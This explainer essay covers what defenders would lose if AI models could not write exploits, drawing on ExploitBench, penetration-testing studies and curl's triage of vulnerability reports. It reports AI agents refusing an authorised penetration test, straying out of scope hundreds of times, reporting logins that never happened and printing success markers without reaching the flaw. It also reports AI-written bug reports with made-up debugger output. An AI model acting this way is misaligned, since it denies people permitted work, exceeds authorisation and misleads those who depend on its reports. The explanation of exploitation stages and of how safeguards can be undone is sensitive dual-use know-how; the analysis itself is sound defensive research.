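# Defensive uses of exploit development that would be lost if AI models had the skill removed

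## What an exploit is, and what removing the skill from a model means

An exploit is an input or a program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's security rules forbid, such as running code on another person's machine or reading secrets. Criminals and spies write exploits to break into systems, and defenders write them to find out whether a break-in would work before somebody else tries it. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of this work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, found that by November 2026 AI agents could discover flaws in real software and prove them real without human help. This was true even of agents built on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions.

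One proposed response is to make AI models unable to write exploits at all. Neither attackers nor defenders could then get this help from those models. How much defenders would lose depends on how much of an exploit their work needs.

The flaw that an exploit uses is called a vulnerability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects official definitions of the word in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, where the most common wording is a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". Exploiting a flaw is harder than triggering it, and sometimes takes weeks of further work.

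### From a long surname to a takeover

MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that asks for the user's last name and reserves space for 20 characters. The program doesn't check the length of the input, so if someone types "Very_very_long_last_name", which has 24 characters, it copies them all and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This flaw is the classic buffer overflow. Programmers have known about it for decades, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI call such flaws "unforgivable defects" in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*. The classic version still ranked 11th in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek.

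Turning the long surname into a takeover takes several steps, which together make up the exploitation ladder. First, the attacker's input must reach the flawed line. In MITRE's example that takes no effort, because the program asks for the name. A large server might run the flawed copying code only after a login, or only for one rare kind of message, and a flaw that no outsider's input can reach may be harmless.

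The surplus letters can crash the program. The computer often stores a return address near the buffer, which is the place in the program where work resumes once the current routine finishes. If the surplus letters overwrite that address, the processor jumps to a meaningless location and the operating system shuts the program down. A name that is only slightly too long may overwrite only unused memory, and the program then carries on normally, so a run without a crash does not prove that the flaw is absent. At this stage an attacker can knock a service offline by crashing it, but does not yet control anything.

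An attacker starts to control memory by working out where each character of the input lands, then choosing characters that change a particular neighbouring value to a particular new one. In complex software this usually means building a reusable tool, which exploit developers call a primitive, that reads or writes memory on demand. With enough control over memory, the attacker can replace the meaningless address with a chosen one and so decide what the processor runs next. The attacker reaches the final stage, code execution, when that address leads to instructions that do what the attacker wants. The attacker may have inserted these instructions or may combine fragments of the program's own code.

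Modern systems have protections that make it harder for an attacker to get beyond a crash, and MITRE describes the usual ones. A canary is a secret value placed next to the return address, and the program stops if an overflow has changed it. Address randomisation moves code around in memory so that the attacker does not know where to jump. Other protections mark regions of memory as data, so that instructions an attacker puts there will not run. None of these protections is complete. An attacker who triggers the canary still crashes the program, and exploits frequently get around randomisation with a second bug that discloses an address. On a well-protected system, the crash alone often does not show whether an attacker could take over the system after much more work or could only crash the program.

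### Measuring the climb

Many tests of AI models on this kind of work have recorded only pass or fail, and often a crash counted as a pass. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the work into 16 separate achievements, called capability flags, and sorts them into five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest. It tests models on 41 known and since-repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in the Chrome browser. The usual protections stay on, and one of them, the V8 sandbox, matters for understanding the tiers. It isolates the memory that holds a page's objects, so a flaw in the engine at first gives an attacker free access only to that memory.

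| Tier | Flags | What the model has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 5: coverage | 2 (the affected function; the affected lines) | The input reaches the flawed code |
| 4: triggering | 3 (different behaviour; a memory-error report; a crash) | The flawed version misbehaves |
| 3: primitives inside the sandbox | 4 (finding an object's address; forging an object; reading; writing) | Control over memory within the enclosure |
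| 2: general primitives | 5 (three kinds of address leak; reading anywhere; writing anywhere) | Control over the memory of the whole process |
| 1: takeover | 2 (redirecting execution; running chosen code) | Control over what runs next, then code execution |

The model works as an agent that can run commands and see the results. It receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that repaired it and a set of debugging tools. Lee and Brumley supply no reference PoC (a ready-made input that triggers the flaw), but they left in the tests included with many of the patches, which already trigger a basic capability. This makes the lower tiers easier to reach than they would be from the description alone. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. It can submit any number of attempts within those turns and keeps every flag it earns.

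A program does the grading, without a human or AI judge. For the crash flag, it runs the same input on the flawed and repaired versions and checks that only the flawed one crashes. For higher flags, it sets challenges. To test reading anywhere in memory, for example, it hides a random number outside the sandbox and checks whether the attempt can fetch it. It repeats the challenges three times with memory rearranged, and an attempt must succeed every time. Because of this repetition, 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address the model had guessed or seen earlier earned no credit.

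The steps vary widely in difficulty. On the flaws that Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, took all the way to code execution, it had its first primitives within about 40 turns but finished between turns 110 and 200. Other researchers have since adopted the scale. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of agents on long exploitation tasks, reports the share of runs at tier 2 or above separately, because several public models reach tier 3 but struggle to get further.

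The ladder fits some flaws better than others. Lee and Brumley regard an attack on a web application as essentially a single step, because the attacker either reads the forbidden file or does not. A demonstration of such a flaw may therefore already do what the exploit does, leaving a developer no intermediate step at which to separate safe help from dangerous help. Even inside V8, flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript into machine instructions rarely cause a crash. They produce wrong instructions instead, so a test that waits for a crash misses them. Tier 1 is also still some way from a finished weapon, since Lee and Brumley leave out of their grading the work of evading security software, staying on the machine afterwards, and making the exploit work when the attacker is unsure which version the victim runs.

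### What each defensive job needs

A proof of concept (PoC) is a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger a vulnerability. For memory flaws, it usually corresponds to tier 4. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, points out that a PoC shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, "not that an attacker could use it ...".

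Proof of vulnerability (PoV) is a closely related term. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated security systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA, it means an input that makes the program crash under test. Lbath and colleagues use it more widely, for any input or procedure that shows a flaw is real, up to and including a working exploit. Under this wider usage, two results that are three tiers apart can both be called PoVs.

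Triage means deciding which reported flaws are real and which to fix first. A PoC is often enough to show that a flaw is real, but deciding its priority may require primitives or a full exploit. Lee and Brumley argue that a report that yields a crash within fifty turns deserves a different priority from one that reaches tier 2 with the same effort. Someone checking a patch needs a PoC or a PoV to run against the repaired program. Lbath and colleagues consider passing that check necessary but not sufficient, because a patch can stop one input without fixing the cause.

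A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. It demands the most skill in exploit development, because testers need exploits that work, often several in a row. According to one definition in NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing*, testers usually look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would.

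The people who write detection rules need less. A detection rule is a pattern or condition that a security tool uses to recognise an attack, and CISA's glossary, *Explore Terms*, lists it under "attack signature". Rule writers need a sample of the attack, at least a PoC, to see what the pattern has to match and to check that the finished rule catches it.

Little in the technical content marks any of this as defensive. Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into four tasks (discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch) and judge that only patching is primarily defensive, while the other three can serve attackers and defenders alike. A triage analyst's exploit differs from an attacker's in whose machine it runs on and who gave permission, and neither shows reliably in the text of a request to an AI model.

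### Removing a skill and blocking it

A language model's skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Removing a skill means the weights no longer hold it, or never did. A developer can try to do this by keeping material about exploits out of the training data, or by unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a chosen skill from an existing model while keeping the rest.

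Omitting the skill from training is hard because a model that reads and writes code well already has much of what exploit writing requires. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The model could still write exploits, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability. Leaving out exploit-writing exercises is also a weaker measure than filtering out every text on the subject.

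Blocking stops the model from answering but leaves the skill in its weights. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or use a classifier, a separate automated screen that monitors the conversation and cuts it off. Anthropic uses a two-stage screen on Claude Opus 5. A probe examines the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything it flags to a second language model. The system then combines both results to determine whether to block. Under verified access, the developer checks a user's identity and work, then lifts some of the blocks. Anthropic does this for defenders through its Cyber Verification Program.

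Testing a model with its safeguards off shows whether the developer has removed the skill or only blocked its use. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on exploit tasks this way and found that the model had the ability. After a successful removal, the same test would show no such ability.

Refusal is harder to distinguish from removal because it is also trained into the model's weights. A downloaded copy of the model includes the refusal training, but it also includes the underlying skill, and anyone who can train that copy further may be able to undo the refusal. A classifier that runs on the developer's servers is not included in the copy. Removal has an advantage here because a person who downloads or steals the weights gets a model without the skill, provided that the erasure holds up against retraining.

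That advantage has a drawback for defenders, because a skill missing from the weights is missing for everyone who uses that copy, and changing permissions can't restore it. With a block, the developer can lift it for one hospital's penetration testers and leave it in place for everyone else. The developer could keep a second, unaltered copy for vetted users, but then the skill still exists, and the developer has to decide who may use it, much as with a block.

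The loss to defenders therefore has to be assessed job by job, because some defensive work needs no exploit, some needs a crash, and some needs a full working exploit. The loss also depends on who else can do what the model no longer can. A human specialist might do the work, for a fee and on their own schedule. Another company's model or an open-weight model might also do it. Lbath and colleagues found that, on twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models tend to match the scores of closed models about eight months later.

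## Penetration testing: breaking in with permission

Penetration testers need working exploits at some stages of a test, and a published one is often good enough. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) documents a test on a live network in enough detail to show what each stage needs. Ten security professionals attacked the computer science networks of a large research university, and AI agents were assigned the same task.

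### One test, from scope to retest

The test began with a written scope that listed 12 sections of the network, with about 8,000 machines on them. Seven sections were open to the internet, and testers could reach the other five only over the university's private connection. Each tester received an account with a student's permissions. The university's disclosure policy protected testers who followed its rules and forbade destructive actions. This stage needs no exploit, but the work that follows would be a crime without it.

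Next the testers mapped the network, using free scanning programs to list the machines and the services each one offered, such as web pages or remote logins. Mapping doesn't require an exploit either, but a large scan can overload a service much as a deliberate flood of traffic would.

To find weaknesses, the testers ran automated checks for known flaws and guessed the addresses of hidden web pages, then reviewed the output by hand. The strongest testers reviewed it thoroughly, while weaker ones trusted their tools and missed things. A tester may also send a probe at this stage to see how a service reacts, but that is at most a proof of concept.

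The testers then got in by several routes. Some machines still had default or weak passwords, so a tester could log in. Others ran outdated versions of a Dell server-management program, and an existing exploit usually works against old flaws like those. The testers also used SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed into a web page reach the database as a command. One such flaw was in one of the university's own login pages, and an attack on a page like that has to be tailored to it. The testers used a free program that tries variations until one works.

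Once inside, testers try to reach other machines (lateral movement) and gain higher permissions (privilege escalation). At the university they reused passwords they had found along the way, which required no exploit. A tester without a password often has to attack the operating system. A published exploit works there only if the owner has not installed the patch, so on a fully patched machine the tester needs a new exploit or a configuration mistake.

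A penetration test's final report needs evidence from the exploits that worked. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) contrasts a client's report with a hacking contest. A contestant proves the break-in by capturing the hidden flag, but a client who reads about a vulnerability has only the tester's word for it and may pay to repair something that was never broken. Lin and colleagues rewarded proof in their scoring. A tester who exploited a flaw earned points for both finding and exploiting it, while one who only confirmed that the conditions for the flaw were present earned the points for finding it minus a fifth of the exploitation points. If each part were worth five points, exploiting the flaw would earn ten and confirming it four. They acknowledge that ordinary tests favour flaws that are easy to exploit, so their scores give difficult exploits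 more weight than most clients would.

After the owner repairs the flaws, the tester attacks again, usually starting with the original exploit. A careful tester also adapts the exploit to try variations, in case the patch stops only the original input.

### What breaking in shows that a scan does not

A vulnerability scanner mostly compares software versions and settings with a list of known problems. A penetration test tries to exploit the weaknesses it finds, and it complements scans without replacing them. Young distinguishes the two in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation from the council that maintains the card industry's security rules.

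The attempt shows whether an attacker can reach the flaw on the system as it actually runs. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of how testing on a copy can mislead. AI agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a PoC that they had run on a local installation. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found many false positives. Some of the flaws were exploitable only in the test environment, because the agents had overlooked settings that were different in the live one.

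Trying to exploit a flaw also tests the defences around it. A filter in front of a website may reject the malicious request, or a security team may notice the intrusion and cut it off. A scanner's list of flaws doesn't show whether either defence would work. The university test did not show whether the security team would have caught the intrusion, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped.

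Other flaws become serious only in combination. Suppose a tester is examining an online shop that wrote its own customer portal. When a search fails, the portal's error page reveals the name and location of a settings file, which is a minor leak by itself. The portal's invoice download also never checks whether the requested file is one of the customer's invoices. The tester uses it to download the settings file and finds a password inside. An administrator has used the same password on the internal backup server, so the tester logs in there and finds copies of every customer record.

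A scanner might list the error page at low severity. It would probably miss the download flaw, because catalogues of known flaws don't cover the shop's own code, and it could not detect the password reuse without having the password. Only the download step needs an exploit, a single request that the tester has to work out for this portal. Without that request, the tester can't make use of the error page or reach the backup server. The shop's staff also learn that fixing any one of the three flaws would have stopped this attack.

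### The rules that require these tests

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Requirement 11.4, as reproduced by WithPCI, calls for regular penetration tests from outside and inside the network and for correction of the exploitable flaws they uncover. Under requirement 11.4.3, a business must have its outer defences tested at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. The tester may be an employee, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. Under requirement 11.4.4, the testing "is repeated to verify the corrections." The method must cover both applications and the network beneath them, and take account of threats from the past year, according to the text on Cloudaware.

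The European Union goes further for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval. Article 26, as reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires the test to cover several or all of a firm's critical or important functions, on the live systems that support them. FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, quotes the legal definition, under which the test is "bespoke", meaning that the testers design it for the firm, and "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors". The largest banks must use external testers.

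Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 later added detailed rules and, according to its text on Springlex, mirrors TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests. The attackers must work for at least 12 weeks and report within four weeks of finishing, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. Attackers and defenders then go through the attacks together, which is known as purple teaming.

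A human can do all of this. The rules create a steady demand for exploits, and DORA creates demand for exploits that resemble those current attackers use, but the rules don't specify whether a human or an AI model must write them.

### AI agents and ten professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues built an agent system, ARTEMIS, for the university test. One language model supervises and assigns tasks, others carry them out in parallel, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. One version ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used supervising models from several companies, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 carrying out the tasks. The professionals each committed at least ten hours, and Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it.

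| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an earlier research agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

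The mixed version beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour to run, about the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour but beat only half the professionals, and nearly half of its submissions were wrong. In one case ARTEMIS reported successful logins with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page.

The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS handled that page badly because the agent could work only through text commands. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old Dell management server, but none of the professionals did, because modern browsers refused to load the server's page and they gave up.

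Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. With the hints, the agent found each flaw at least once, so they concluded that it had much more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Lack of exploit skill didn't limit the agent on this network, but this is only weak evidence that testers could do without that skill, since the agent already had it and could spend its time looking for targets.

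Two other agent systems, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without a refusal, which Lin and colleagues attribute to differences in how the systems set up and instruct the models. The models already had the skill, but refusals kept Claude Code and MAPTA from using it in an authorised test.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, and Lin and colleagues had too few testers to run meaningful statistical tests. The models are also old now. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had since beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

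### The same test with and without a model

The university test compared AI agents with people, but most testers who use AI work alongside it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that helps. They used a purpose-built network instead of a live one, which allowed a fairer comparison. They paired 40 testers by experience and randomly gave one tester in each pair an AI model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same company network, which had one internet-facing zone and three internal zones behind a firewall. The testers with AI used Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because it seldom interrupted authorised work on safety grounds. They also ran it once with no human involved.

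| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI found more and scored higher. The agent working alone found plenty in the outer zone, but kept working on one application there and never got further. Several human testers did better by telling the model to drop a target when it was making no progress.

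AI assistance also had drawbacks. Testers with AI made 505 out-of-scope attempts, against 8 for the others, although four people accounted for most of them. On a client's live network, any of these attempts could have reached a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Reviewers also rejected about a quarter of the AI group's findings. The rate for the other group works out to roughly a fifth, which means much of the extra checking came from the larger number of reports.

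Yu and colleagues took the whole model away from one group, including its help with mapping and report writing. Removing only the exploit skill would take away less, so the gap between the groups is best read as an upper limit on what testers in this setting would lose. The study does not show how much of the gap comes from exploits, though the team's survey of 167 people with testing experience gives a hint. Around 90% of those who answered about writing, adapting or running exploits used AI in more than a quarter of the cases where they had to do so. Nearly all the responses came from mainland China, and practice elsewhere may differ.

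A study by NetSPI and Synack also supports pairing human testers with AI agents. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts*, reports that the companies ran 22 combinations of models and supporting software on five web applications and compared the results with 425 assessments by human testers in their training programme. The best model found 44% of the known issues, against 49% for entry-level humans. On every application, a human and an agent together found more than either did alone, though the companies sell penetration tests and so have an interest in that conclusion. Better supporting software could focus a model's work but did not give it new testing skills, which suggests that a client could not easily make up for a removed skill by buying better software.

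Regulated tests currently depend less on AI exploits. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 26 threat-led testing providers by CREST, an industry body. Four in five used AI for more than experiments, most often for reporting and then for reconnaissance. Neither task needs an exploit. Some also used AI to help develop tools and attack paths. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question let AI run tests on its own.

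Part of the reason may be that long attacks remain difficult to automate. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a review of 111 studies, which found that agents manage single stages but lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between them. One research system, Incalmo, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, but when Lin and colleagues tried it with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled during mapping and found nothing.

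### Whether public exploit tools are enough

Penetration testers were using exploits long before language models existed. Metasploit, the best-known public framework, is a free collection of ready-made exploits that a tester can select and run. If collections like this already cover the work, removing the skill of exploit development from AI models would have little effect on testers.

That is largely true for known flaws and careless settings. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* lists the most serious problems that ARTEMIS found at the university. They included Dell servers with default passwords, which a tester can get into without writing an exploit, and a shared folder that let outsiders plant files. A model without the skill might still help a tester choose and run a public exploit, if the removal left that ability intact.

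Custom software is harder to test, because nobody publishes an exploit for a program that only one company runs. Public tools help somewhat by automating attacks on common types of flaw, as they did with SQL injection at the university. They help much less with errors in an application's own logic, such as the shop's invoice download, where someone has to work out what the program was supposed to forbid. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* considers agents well suited to these flaws because they can form a guess about a particular application and test it, which humans often do by hand.

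Frameworks also have a gap for newly disclosed flaws, because someone has to write each exploit before a framework can include it. Until then, the tester must write one or leave the flaw untested. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, so testers now face this choice more often. The time between disclosure and attack did not noticeably change, so the evidence so far doesn't show that testers have less time for each flaw.

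A public exploit can also fail because defences around the target block it. Makers of security tools study public exploits, so a blocked attempt may mean only that a tool recognised the published version. The tester has to change the exploit to find out whether the flaw is still open. This is especially important in a threat-led test, because a capable attacker would change it too.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that a traditional exploit tool targets one concrete flaw, whereas building an agent is more like teaching students how to test. An exploit framework therefore contains exploits for known flaws, and someone still has to develop them for new ones.

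Skilled people can do that without AI. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a tester working without a model got the highest score, 158, and two testers without AI entered the internal network through a gateway that the AI group failed to get past. But the median score was 13 without AI and 56.5 with it. If exploit writing accounts for much of that difference, removing that skill from models would hurt ordinary testers more than the best ones, and clients who cannot hire the best would notice the loss.

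## Triage: proving which reported flaws are real

People who maintain software mostly hear about flaws from strangers and have to work out which reports are true. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Many billions of copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures on its security reports for years.

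### The flood of reports at curl

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which offers rewards for vulnerability reports. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in the programme's earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

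Each report took work whether or not it was true. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who were getting three or four reports a week. Assessing one took hours to several days and usually occupied more than one of them. If one report in twenty is real, that team works for nearly six weeks to find a single vulnerability. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one false report in which the function supposedly at fault did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger output was made up.

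curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Reports dropped off at first, then rose again from March, and they were much better. By April the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025, according to daniel.haxx.se. The maintainers were so overworked that they took no reports from the public in July. The relief was brief. In October about ten new reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days after it, as Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026. Since 26 October the project has asked people to file all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, put this change down entirely to the flood.

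In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says false reports have practically disappeared since the spring, even though AI played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, and without a bounty there is less reason to send in guesses. Reporters also now tend to attach a good proof of concept (PoC). Stenberg says writing one used to be really complicated, and "now it's just a prompt or two". These PoCs are the part of the improvement most at risk if models lose the skill of exploit development. A model might still find the flaw and describe it at length, but the reporter would have no PoC for the maintainer to run.

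### What a proof settles

A maintainer who receives a report without a PoC has to judge its argument by finding the code, checking that an outsider's input can reach it, and making sure that no earlier check would reject that input. An AI-written report can be wrong on any of these points and still read well. With a PoC, the maintainer builds the affected version, runs the PoC and watches what happens. A PoC for the made-up report in Stenberg's slides would have failed almost at once, because the function it needed to call doesn't exist.

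A PoC still doesn't show that an attacker gains anything, and at curl this has become the harder question. In November the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software. They came with reproducers, which are ready-to-run PoCs. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

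Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, but only five of those were security problems. The project had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity grade, so some of the other 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) describes a procedure in which maintainers first label a public report ASSESS, then mark it NONE, LOW or MEDIUM, and will reconsider if someone makes a convincing case. A working exploit would be among the most convincing evidence anyone could offer.

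One report from September did come with a working exploit. Luna Tong at Anthropic had found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. If someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could sometimes put its own data in that memory and take control of curl. Tong supplied a complete, reproducible setup in which this led to code execution. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, graded it HIGH and shortened the release schedule by two weeks, as Stenberg recounts in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026).

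Stenberg thinks a real attack would be extremely difficult, because the upload must be about the right size and the memory must be laid out in a particular way. Most attempts would only crash the program. A report of the crash alone would have shown the team the most likely outcome and left it to guess at the worst one. The team stopped short of rating the flaw CRITICAL because an attack depends on so many conditions.

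### The arithmetic of a proof step

Suppose an automated detector examines 1,000 suspicious places in a large program, and 50 of them are real vulnerabilities. It flags 45 of the real ones (90%) and 95 of the 950 harmless ones (10%). Although this is a good detector, only 45 of its 140 reports (32%) are correct, because harmless places are so much more common.

Now an AI system tries to write a PoC for each of the 140 reports. We assume it reproduces 60% of the real flaws and wrongly "reproduces" 1% of the false ones.

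| | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places examined | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Flagged, with a PoC that appears to work | 27 | about 1 | 97% |
| Flagged, without one | 18 | about 94 | 16% |

A maintainer who starts with the reports that have a PoC wastes almost no time. With unsorted reports, the maintainer would have to assess about 84 on average to find 27 real flaws, which is much more work when each report takes hours or days.

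A team that discarded every report without a PoC would leave 18 real flaws unfixed, compared with the five the detector missed. A failed attempt at a PoC halves the chance that a report is real, from 32% to 16%, but 16% is still three times the rate among the original 1,000 places. A team that still reads every report can use the PoCs to decide which to handle first, but it saves fewer hours overall.

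Most of the gain depends on the assumption that the PoC step wrongly accepts only 1% of false reports. If it accepted 20%, there would be 19 bad proofs alongside the 27 good ones, and only 59% of the proofs would be correct. The gain in practice therefore depends on how close real systems come to the assumed rates.

### Systems that write the proofs

CVE-GENIE is a team of AI agents that reproduces vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue, a public, numbered list of known vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), the agents copy the original vulnerable project into an isolated virtual machine and try to exploit it, and the system checks for success with a hidden flag, as in a hacking contest. It reproduced 51% of 841 vulnerabilities at $2.77 each.

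Its failures are weak evidence that a flaw isn't real, because all 841 cases were known vulnerabilities. Of the roughly 410 failures, the agents could not set up the software in 110, ran out of time or money in 198, and hit other technical errors in 52.

At that price, an organisation could try once to exploit every new vulnerability for less than $700 a day. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, put the number of new vulnerabilities at about 248 a day as of March 2026. Harder targets cost far more. Chen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which took about $4,000 and hundreds of runs to produce two working exploits.

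CVE-GENIE starts from flaws that somebody has already confirmed and described. AXE, a system for web applications (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), starts closer to the position of a maintainer with a vague new report. It has the source code and a running copy of the application, but all it is told about the flaw is the suspected type of weakness and its place in the code. One agent plans the attack, another reads the code to answer the planner's questions, and a third sends requests to the running copy. A separate program then checks whether the attack achieved something concrete, such as reading data without permission. If it did, the system writes a PoC with instructions for repeating it.

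AXE exploited 30% of 40 critical web flaws within five attempts. Two earlier AI tools that had no access to the report or the source code managed 10%. A single agent with the same information as AXE managed 17.5%, so even a rough report is a considerable help in proving a flaw. Most failures came from agents that misunderstood the weakness or didn't meet some condition for the attack. All 40 flaws were real, but AXE left 28 unproved, so Sajadi and colleagues say that a failed run does not disprove a report, which should stay in the queue for a human.

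A proof of concept (PoC) can also report success without triggering the flaw. In PoC-Gym, a system for flaws in Java software, a language model reads the flaw's description and the software's source code, then writes a small Java program meant to trigger the flaw. The program must finish without an error and print a marker to signal success. In some runs the model also gets a trace, which is a path that a code-analysis tool has worked out from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and the program must reach the end of that path. If a check fails, the model gets feedback and tries again.

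*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports 116 apparently valid PoCs in 338 runs. Only 65 of them reached the known location of the flaw, covering 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities in the test. The other 51 passed the system's own checks without reaching the vulnerable code, partly because the model writes the line that announces success. The traces can also mislead, and one ended at a line that only logged an error.

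These figures don't translate directly into the 1% in the example, because PoC-Gym covered only real flaws. But they do show that a PoC is only as reliable as the check used to validate it. The check that exposed the 51 bad PoCs relied on locations taken from the eventual patch, which a maintainer with a new report doesn't have yet.

*Antiproof*, by Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), addresses this by requiring more than a trigger. Its system learns patterns from past vulnerabilities, scans a program for similar code, and requires two proofs for each candidate. The first, the PoV, must break a security rule in an isolated test. The second, a proof of exploitability, must attack a realistic copy of the whole target system and give the attacker a new ability, such as reading files or running code. The system checks this with a challenge that the model can't meet by printing a message,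 similar to the hidden random numbers in ExploitBench. The second proof excludes flaws that work only in a test program with privileges no outsider would have.

The scanner detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities. The full process then produced 510 proofs of exploitability across 50 widely used systems. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and 12 have received CVE numbers so far. Some of these would let an attacker take over the software that companies use to train and run language models. The weak point is the realistic copy, because AI agents infer from the documentation how people normally install each system and which inputs an attacker controls. If they infer wrongly, a sound proof may apply to a setup that nobody uses.

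Removing exploit skills from the underlying models would hurt AXE and Antiproof most. They prove a flaw is real by producing a working attack, so a model that could only produce a crash would be of little use to them. PoC-Gym needs less exploit skill, at least for flaws that a short test program can trigger.

### Deciding what to fix first

Organisations that run other people's software usually know a flaw is real, because it has a CVE number, but they may have thousands to fix. Many rank them by severity on a standard scale called CVSS. Others use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw within the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on facts such as the flaw's age, type and vendor, and whether exploit code for it exists.

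Exploits therefore already influence which flaws get fixed first, but only crudely. As Shaikh points out, EPSS registers only that exploit code exists, not whether it works. Another scheme, SSVC, distinguishes between no exploitation, a proof of concept and active attacks, but a person has to select the category.

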